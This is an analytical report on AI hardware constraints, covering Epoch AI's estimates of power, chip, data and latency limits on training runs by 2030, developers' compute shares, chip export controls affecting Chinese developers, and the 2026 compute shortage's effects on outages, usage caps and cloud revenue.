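Epoch AI estimated separately how large a run each limit would allow:

| Limit | Available to one training run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
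| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays between chips) | up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. But it thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power stations and very few can build leading-edge chip factories.

Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, and lower-precision arithmetic to double that. It also expected runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these cut the power needed for a given amount of compute 24-fold:

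27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

OpenAI internally forecasts having "low double-digit" gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that level, one such run would take roughly half of OpenAI's power if the chips were as efficient as Epoch AI expected for 2030. The same run would be out of reach with 2023 chips, because at 40% of peak speed it would occupy about 21 million H100s for nine months, slightly more than all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

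### Why can't more chips remove the latency limit?

A model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before, so the chips can't start on the second layer until they have finished the first. In training, every batch of text goes forward through all the layers to produce predictions and then back through them to produce corrections. A large model spreads each layer over many chips, which have to exchange results before the next layer can begin. Each exchange takes some microseconds however many chips there are. Only when the whole batch is finished does the software adjust the parameters and start the next one. The shortest possible training time is therefore:

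number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

A developer with more chips can process larger batches, and so needs fewer of them. But beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch hardly improves the adjustment to the model's parameters, because most of the extra examples would change the parameters in the same direction as the others. Epoch AI used 60 million tokens as the practical maximum batch size.

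In its most favourable example, a model with 700 trillion parameters trains on 14 quadrillion tokens in about 233 million batches. For the run to finish in nine months, each batch can take only a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers at a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. The run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The example assumes that all the chips sharing a layer are in the same server. If they are spread over several servers, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds and the largest possible run falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

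Even that is 35 times the 2030 forecast. Epoch AI assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Under this assumption, the minimum training time grows with compute to the power of two-thirds, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need at least three or four weeks. Developers already train for longer than that.

Engineers have also reduced the delays since 2024. Epoch AI's calculation used servers of eight closely linked chips, but Nvidia's current racks link 72, so more of the exchanges stay inside one rack. New Nvidia software schedules the exchange of parameters separately for each matrix multiplication, so much of the exchange happens while the chips are calculating. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that when Nvidia tripled a cluster from 4,096 to 12,288 chips, training a model with 2 trillion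 parameters became 2.95 times as fast.

But 12,288 chips is a small cluster by frontier standards. At the speed Nvidia measured, the cluster would take almost 15 months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Sparse models such as Kimi K2.6 also make the problem worse, because each token has to travel to whichever chips hold the parameters it uses. Nvidia warns that small delays at every layer can add up until extra chips no longer speed up training.

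### Is the largest training run still growing?

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. The largest run it knows of is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is itself uncertain, since Epoch AI worked it out from xAI's often vague public statements. The 2030 forecast is 400 times higher, so the time to reach it is:

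years = log(400) ÷ log(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Years needed | Counting from Grok 4's release | Counting from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 3.7 | spring 2029 | summer 2030 |
| Fourfold | 4.3 | autumn 2029 | spring 2031 |
| 2.5-fold | 6.5 | early 2032 | mid-2033 |

The bottom row uses the recent growth in the computing power of newly sold chips. The last column assumes that nobody has trained a larger model since Grok 4. That is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training compute. On the fivefold trend, the largest run would now be close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4's.

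The hardware for a run of that size exists. Colossus 2 could finish it in about four months at 40% of its peak speed if its owner used the whole site for that alone. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, was training Grok 5 there in May while renting part of its capacity to Anthropic, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Grok 5 was still unreleased in November, when Elon Musk predicted that it would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

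Single sites should be able to keep up with the fivefold trend for at least another year. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The trend reaches 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, which is about six months of the site's full capacity. Continuing the trend through 2027 is therefore physically possible, but only for a developer willing to devote one of the world's largest data centres to it for that long.

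### How can a developer outgrow the world's supply?

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled each year. It could grow faster than the world because it started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers had this much compute in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
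| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than its earlier count of 15 million, but that only 12–16 million were installed and running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30% of those running, and all five developers probably used less than half.

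The rest went to other uses. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook. Smaller developers also use some, as do image and video generation, biology and robotics. A frontier developer with enough money can outbid all of these for chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that the two or three largest developers would each end up with 15–20% of the world's compute.

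Worked out year by year, Epoch AI's example of two fast-growing firms shows how long this can last. They start with 20 of the world's 100 units of compute and quadruple them each year, while the world's total triples:

| Year | World | Two firms | Their share | Growth in everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
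| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

In the sixth year the two firms would need more compute than exists. Others would be constrained earlier, since their growth falls by more than half between the first year and the fifth. If three or four developers grew at this pace instead of two, the available compute would run out sooner.

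After that, frontier developers can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry does too. Epoch AI calculated that this would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, even as computing gets cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 8% of the world's current economic output. Analysts expect the hyperscalers' spending to be nearly flat over those years. In that case, frontier training runs would probably grow at a rate closer to that of the world's chip supply (the bottom row of the table of dates) and would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2032 or 2033.

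A developer can also make its biggest run grow faster than its total compute by training for longer. Epoch AI found in 2024 that runs had been getting about 20% longer each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, that makes the biggest run grow 4.8-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend. But Epoch AI doubts that runs will exceed a year, because methods improve so quickly that a model trained for longer would be out of date on release.

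### What do developers use their compute for?

The final training run of a new model uses a small part of a developer's compute. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to inference, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis. Most of the $5 billion probably paid for experiments and unreleased models. In 2025, the company divided its compute about evenly between research and inference.

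That change slowed the growth of its research capacity. OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, but if those proportions applied to the chips it had at the end of each year, its compute for research and development grew only 3.2-fold, from about 276,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000. With the 2024 split, research and development would have had over 1.2 million. Serving customers therefore left OpenAI's researchers with about 30% less compute than they might have expected, though they also benefit from customers' revenue, which helps to pay for the chips.

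The same figures suggest that the 2030 forecast may be too high. Epoch AI assumed that the largest company would hold a third of American AI power capacity and could use 80% of that share for one training run. If the company needs half of its capacity for customers and half of the remainder for experiments, only 25% is left for the run. On Epoch AI's central estimate of 30 gigawatts for American AI data centres in 2030, that is about 2.5 gigawatts, enough for 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a run of the forecast size would come about seven months later.

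Developers can try to avoid that delay by taking compute from experiments. In a year, 870,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed perform about 11 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 22 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Suppose a developer with this much research compute wants to use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for one final training run and the remaining 6 × 10²⁷ for experiments. If a shortage cuts the total by a fifth and the developer protects the final run, the compute for experiments falls by 37%. The next model could then arrive on time and at full size, and only later models would suffer, because their developers would have fewer tested ideas to work with.

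### Can better algorithms replace experiments?

A better training method can improve a model as much as a much larger training run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far more capable than GPT-4, but took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly half as much. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on an exceptionally large scale, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspected that xAI's competitors had improved their methods in ways that xAI had not.

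Better algorithms can replace some of the compute in the final training run, but they can less easily replace the experiments developers use to find those algorithms and check that they work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has explained that developers need to be confident in their method before they commit to a long, expensive run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the large companies were using a lot of compute to find the best training recipes.

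Small experiments save compute but can mislead, because what works best for a small model may not suit a large one, as with K2-Horizon's data mixes. If experiments have to grow along with the final model, the compute they need also rises several-fold a year. Researchers can run fewer experiments by choosing them well and by reading what other developers publish. But the frontier companies publish little about their methods, so each has to repeat some work that a competitor has already done.

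SpaceX shows that hardware alone is not enough to keep up with the leading developers. Its Colossus data centre had plenty of spare capacity in 2025, yet the head of its AI division told employees in November 2026 that the company was falling behind Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Musk conceded the same month that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was not as good as Opus 5.5.

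Anthropic is the opposite case. It had about 30% less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 and says it is compute-constrained. But in September 2026 Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164 on a general index of capabilities, just behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, and ahead of it on software engineering. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks later. Frequent releases don't prove that new models are arriving as fast as they would with ample hardware, because a developer can release several models based on one pre-training run. Anthropic evidently thinks more compute would help. Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted much more of SpaceX's capacity, possibly another 10 gigawatts, though he may have an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic.

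### What happened when China was cut off from chips?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which has made hardware much scarcer for Chinese developers than for American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since then ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the figure could be anywhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's total, which implies that the country had about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone.

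China's own chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about a hundredfold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than Chinese factories could until 2028 or 2029. Measured by peak speed, those chips would provide one and a half times as much computing power as China had in total at the end of 2025.

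Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At 40% of peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take six months there, compared with less than two weeks on Colossus 2. The real difference is probably greater, because Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million.

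Even so, Chinese models are not far behind. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, and Bogaart and colleagues report that they have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on tests of cybersecurity skills.

The gap in training compute is much larger than that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, which is a lag of 2.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year. If compute alone determined quality, Chinese models should be years behind the frontier rather than months.

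### Why are Chinese models so close?

Chinese developers have been able to use more chips than China has by renting them in foreign data centres. American rules generally allowed this until recently, according to Epoch AI's work on smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimated in May 2026 that cloud companies had about 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent and noted that nothing capped the amount a Chinese customer could use. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese developers rented. Renting a tenth of the 9 million would have raised the compute available to them by almost half.

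On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brings the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast and fall about six months further behind every year.

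That would be a serious slowdown, but it is so far only an expectation from a company that benefits from keeping its access. It also assumes a complete loss of access, although the rule allows for licences. Moonshot could move some work to domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how these chips already serve popular models and are beginning to train them. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

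Chinese developers also benefit from distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 2,000 tokens each, which is a guess, that comes to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text used to pre-train Kimi K2. That is too little to replace pre-training, but distillation is more useful in the later stages of training, where a fairly small number of good solutions can spare a developer much of the trial and error that another company has already done.

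A company at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from, so if OpenAI or Anthropic lost most of its hardware, it could not expect to fall only a few months behind. Chinese developers also need fewer experiments because they can see which kinds of product succeed. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy.

The comparison is also rough for other reasons. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could not have bought nearly as many chips even without export controls. The Chinese government also has different priorities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use across the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence (Chan (2026)). A lag measured on standard tests may also understate how far Chinese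 models are behind on long, unusual tasks that the tests don't cover.

American companies are trying to block distillation of their models while the US government restricts remote access to chips. If Chinese releases become less frequent in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay is due to losing access to hardware and how much to losing access to American models.

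## Have hardware shortages slowed the growth of AI products?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept releasing new models in 2026, but customers could not always use them as much as they wanted. Outages and new usage caps spread in the spring, while some companies' sales were growing faster than ever. Software agents largely caused both the disruptions and the sales growth, because an agent that writes and tests code uses far more tokens than a chatbot, so it brings in more money and takes up more hardware.

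### Outages, caps and a cancelled product

The shortage began before 2026. Microsoft had expected its shortage to ease during the financial year ending June 2026, but it withdrew that forecast in October 2025. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We know we're behind," according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

Anthropic's customers felt the shortage from mid-February, when its services began to fail often. Its programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses Claude, worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime, compared with the 13 minutes allowed by the 99.99% that software companies typically promise. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6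 but moved Retool's agent to an OpenAI model because Anthropic "has just been going down all the time".

A chip shortage may not have been the only cause of the outages. Anthropic's sales more than tripled in about three months, and a service growing that fast would probably have had some outages even with ample hardware.

Several companies also began to ration. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* and the Journal reported these changes:

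| Date in 2026 | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March | Windsurf, a coding tool | Daily and weekly quotas, with extra use at API prices |
| Late March | Claude | Tighter limits from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, and for a while double the usage at quiet times |
| Early April | OpenAI's Codex | Businesses pay by the token instead of by the message, and a new $100 plan allows longer coding sessions |
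| April 10 | GitHub Copilot | New caps, after which users have to wait or switch models |
| April 26 | Sora | OpenAI closes the website and app, with the API due to close in September |

Anthropic also stopped outside tools such as the agent program OpenClaw from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions, Scientific American reported.

Some of these caps would exist even if chips were plentiful. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that a person who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so a $20 subscription can't offer unlimited use. Anthropic's peak-hour limits are better evidence of a shortage, because a company that only wanted to limit the cost of heavy users would have no reason to vary its limits by time of day.

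OpenAI closed Sora partly to free compute for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said the company was making "very tough trades at the moment on things we're not pursuing". Outsiders can't tell how many other products OpenAI never started for lack of compute.

By the autumn, charges had replaced some of the limits imposed in the spring. GitHub Copilot began charging by usage in June. According to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, Copilot's revenue grew more than 60% in one quarter, and the service had 50 million users by July. Anthropic was still short of compute, even with the chips it rented from SpaceX. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in late September with limited capacity, but developers' use of it in the first week grew three and a half times as fast as it had for Gemini 3, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Chip rents eased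 in November, but the large cloud companies had said weeks earlier that they could not meet demand.

### How fast did AI products grow?

Traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. At that pace, it would grow at least sixfold in a year. (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) gives the October figure as 6 million, which would mean 2,500-fold growth by late March.)

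Anthropic's revenue grew faster still. These figures are annualised, meaning that they scale up recent sales to a full year:

| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April | $30 billion |
| May | over $47 billion |
| July–September (average) | about $68 billion |

Anthropic's revenue doubled between February and April, while the outages were driving some customers away. It then rose by about 45% between May and the third quarter, after the company had started renting SpaceX's data centre. Hardware may have contributed to the slowdown, but growth would have slowed anyway, because the first quarter's pace would have meant roughly 80-fold growth in a year, according to Epoch AI.

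Google's growth sped up during the year. Its API handled 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter and 22 billion in the second, a rise of 38% (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026) reported about 32 billion in the third quarter, up another 45% and more than four times the figure a year earlier. The Gemini app grew from 950 million monthly users in July to more than a billion in October.

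The number of daily users of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software, also grew, by nearly 50% in the third quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Token traffic on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells access to many companies' models, rose nearly 17-fold in a year.

AI products kept growing during the hardware shortage. Whether the shortage slowed that growth depends on how much more customers would have bought without it. The best evidence on this comes from the cloud companies, which report their sales every quarter and talk to investors about capacity.

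### What did the cloud companies say they lost?

In January 2026, Microsoft's Amy Hood said that with more chips Azure could have grown "over 40" percent instead of 39%. In April, Google's Sundar Pichai told investors, without giving a figure, that cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand", according to CRN's *Google Cloud’s $80B Run Rate, 800 Percent AI Growth And $462B Backlog*.

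Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, also reported that expensive memory and other parts had added $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital spending for the year, taking it to $220 billion, so about an eleventh of the budget was going on higher prices rather than extra capacity.

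All three businesses nevertheless grew faster in the third quarter than in the second:

| Cloud business | Growth, April–June 2026 | Growth, July–September 2026 | Company's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 43% | 48% | 49–50% for October–December |
| Google Cloud | 82% | 103% | none given here |
| AWS | 37% | 39% | over 40% in both 2027 and 2028 |

The big cloud companies said they were still short of computing capacity. Jassy told investors in October that customers were "gobbling" up capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Hood said demand still exceeded supply at Microsoft, where some capacity from outside suppliers had arrived late (NDTV Profit, *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*). Google, which had always relied on its own data centres, decided to rent capacity from other companies (La Gazette France, *La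 publicité ralentit chez Google*).

### Can these statements be trusted?

Executives have an incentive to blame slow growth on a shortage, which is much easier to admit than weak demand and also justifies spending more. Hood gave the "over 40" figure when answering an analyst who had just said that investors were worried about Azure's growth and Microsoft's rising capital spending.

Logan Kilpatrick, who leads the product team for Google AI Studio, guessed in February that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*. His guess is too loose to be useful. Even 1% a day would make the gap 38 times as large within a year.

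Microsoft's later results support Hood, however. She had told investors to treat the company's Azure forecasts as a guide to how much capacity Azure would get. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft brought some capacity into use early and got more work out of its existing chips. Azure beat its forecast, and Hood said the company had "quickly monetized" the extra capacity. In the third quarter, Azure grew 48% against a forecast of about 45%. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted in The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*, concluded that "the capacity landed and demand filled it." If demand had been the limit, the extra capacity would have gone unused. But companies also like to set forecasts they can beat, and GitHub Copilot's new pricing accounted for some of the amount by which Azure beat its second-quarter forecast.

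Backlogs, which are agreed sales that companies have not yet delivered, are weaker evidence because they include capacity that customers have booked for later years and aren't waiting for now. At the end of September, Alphabet's cloud backlog was $561 billion and Microsoft's was $677 billion, but most of that is for later years. In July, Microsoft expected to deliver only about 30% of its backlog within 12 months.

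Customers may also fail to pay. In January, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog. That share, roughly $280 billion, equals seven years of OpenAI's revenue at the rate it reached in August. In February, OpenAI promised Amazon another $100 billion over eight years, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). If OpenAI can't raise enough money, the cloud companies may have to cancel or renegotiate part of these contracts. Microsoft's backlog has also stopped growing. It was $678 billion in June, so new orders in the third quarter only replaced what the company delivered.

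Adding up each company's lost sales would exaggerate the loss to the industry, because some customers switch to a competitor. When Retool left Anthropic, OpenAI gained a customer. Anthropic itself buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so if one of them has no spare capacity, it can try the others. The industry loses a sale only if no company can serve the customer, or if the company that does has to turn away someone else. OpenAI was also short of compute, so it may well have turned away another customer to serve Retool.

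A shortage can also be hard to see in revenue figures, because scarcity raises prices. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025. If a shortage cuts the amount of computing a company sells by 10% but raises the price by 20%, the company's revenue is higher than it would have been without the shortage.

### How much growth is missing?

Azure is the best worked example. Suppose its sales were 100 at the end of 2024. A year later they were 139, and Hood's "over 40" implies they could have been slightly more than 140. If they could have reached 141, Azure lost 2 points out of a possible 41, or about 5% of its growth. That is a minimum, because Hood considered only moving chips between Microsoft's own businesses, and many of those chips had come into use too late to earn much by the end of the year.

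Azure's later growth gives a better idea of the demand it had been missing. As capacity arrived, growth rose from 39% to 48% in three quarters. If all the demand behind that rise already existed at the end of 2025, Azure could have grown 48% then, and it lost:

(48 − 39) ÷ 48 ≈ 19% of its potential growth

If only half of the demand already existed, Azure could have grown 43.5%, which would put the loss at about 10%. The true loss could be above this range, because Azure was still turning customers away when it grew 48%.

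At the threshold for a significant slowdown, a loss of a quarter, actual growth is three-quarters of potential growth, and a company could have sold this much more than it did:

extra sales, as a share of actual sales = growth ÷ (3 × (1 + growth))

For the three large cloud businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the formula gives:

| Cloud business | Actual sales | Actual growth | Growth if a quarter was lost | Extra sales this requires |
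|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | 64% | $3.6 billion |
| AWS | $46 billion | 39% | 52% | $4.3 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 137% | $5.2 billion |

So the shortage was significant for the three together if, without it, customers would have bought about $13 billion more in the quarter, or 12% more than they did. If all three lost the same share of their growth as Azure did in the example, 10–19%, they lost between $4.5 billion and $9 billion in sales, which is costly but below the threshold.

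Sales of ordinary cloud services make the loss look smaller than it was for AI. In the second quarter, AWS had annualised revenue of $169 billion, up about $46 billion in a year. Its AI business earned a little over $25 billion of that $169 billion. Amazon said only that the AI business had at least doubled, so AI contributed between about $12.5 billion and $25 billion of the increase.

Now suppose the shortage cost AWS 10% of its total potential growth, or about $5 billion. If all the missing sales were AI services, the AI business lost a larger share of its potential growth, between 17% and 29%. Some of the missing sales were probably ordinary computing, though, because agents also use conventional processors, and Microsoft was short of those too.

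Google Cloud's growth is harder to interpret because it includes sales of complete TPU systems, which buyers may not be using yet. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth.

AWS's forecast is a reason to doubt that the loss was much larger. Observer reports that AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $65 billion a year earlier. If AWS had been turning away a huge number of customers, its growth should jump once that equipment is running. Jassy expects growth of more than 40% in 2027 and 2028, which may not be much above the current 39%. But he also expects the shortage to last through 2027, and AWS has to add more sales each year to keep growing at the same rate.

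Anthropic would have had to lose much more to meet the same test. Its revenue rose 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so losing a quarter of its growth would have meant missing sales worth 31% of its actual revenue. That is possible, since Dario Amodei deliberately ordered only enough capacity for weak demand. But Anthropic used most of its compute for research and development. If it was turning away that much business, it could have moved more of those chips to serving customers, and it evidently thought better models were worth more than the lost sales.

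The large cloud companies probably lost 10–20% of their total growth to hardware shortages in the year to September 2026. Their AI services lost a larger share of their growth, perhaps about a quarter. The evidence is too rough to tell whether they were above or below the threshold.

### Which products and users lost most?

Shortages probably held back total usage more than revenue, because the caps fell mainly on people with flat-rate subscriptions. If the number of tokens that all providers process grew tenfold in a year but would have grown 13-fold without the shortages, then the shortages prevented a quarter of the growth. A loss of that size is plausible, given how many heavy users ran into caps. But much of the usage that the caps prevented was worth less to customers than it cost to provide, so some of it would not have happened even with ample hardware if prices had covered the cost.

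Shortages hurt revenue less, and GitHub may even have increased its revenue by using prices to limit demand. OpenAI may also have earned more by running coding agents on the chips it had used for Sora.

The range of products shrank very little. Google launched Omni, a video-generation model, in May, within weeks of Sora's closure. By July, 40% more people were making videos in the Gemini app each day. Sora's users lost a product they liked, but they could still generate video with other tools. Less is known about the products that companies never built. A start-up might have tried some of the ideas OpenAI dropped, but it would have needed hardware too.

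Hardware shortages have most clearly hurt reliability. Anthropic's API was down for about a hundred times as long as business customers normally accept, and some of them left. Businesses that depend on an agent have to do extra work to prepare for outages, such as keeping a second company's model ready. The 98.95% uptime figure covers only one bad period, before Anthropic rented SpaceX's data centre, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

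Hardware shortages hardly affected people who use AI lightly. A short question takes little computing, and Google could serve its billion users partly with small, cheap models. Heavy users on cheap plans were worse off, because a long coding session could use up their allowance within an hour. OpenAI changed its cheaper Codex plan to favour short sessions spread over the week, and people who wanted longer ones could pay $100 a month.

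Small companies that rent chips lost the most flexibility. CoreWeave began asking its smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. That commitment is riskier for a start-up, which may not know whether it will exist in three years, than for a large company, which can usually find a use for chips it has reserved.

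## How accurate were earlier forecasts about AI hardware shortages?

Start-ups had even fewer options in 2023, during generative AI's first chip shortage. That year, several analysts predicted that the lack of chips would slow AI down. In 2024, as the shortage eased, others predicted that computing would stay cheap and plentiful. Enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts, but Epoch AI's predictions of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by 2030 and of lengthening lead times still have years to run.

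### The shortage of 2023

After ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, AI companies all wanted Nvidia's new H100. At the worst point, buyers typically waited 36 to 52 weeks for an H100 server, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware* (2024). Renting was hardly easier. In August 2023, Deccan Herald reported that the head of Hebbia, a software start-up, had asked cloud companies for more chips and either got no reply or joined a four-month waiting list. Eric Jonas, who had just left the University of Chicago to found a drug discovery company, needed only 64 chips for six hours at a time and couldn't find them. Inflection AI, which had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, acquired 22,000 H100s.

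Money helped companies get H100s, but Nvidia also chose its customers. Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, reported that Nvidia gave each customer an allocation and preferred well-known start-ups. CoreWeave, a small cloud company in which Nvidia had invested, had more H100s than Google's cloud business.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told about 20 developers in London that OpenAI lacked the chips to let most customers use GPT-4 with 32,000 tokens of text at a time instead of 8,000. *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) drew on an account by one of the developers, who also said that the shortage was making OpenAI's services slower and less reliable.

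The bottleneck was advanced packaging. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' packaging needs, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023).

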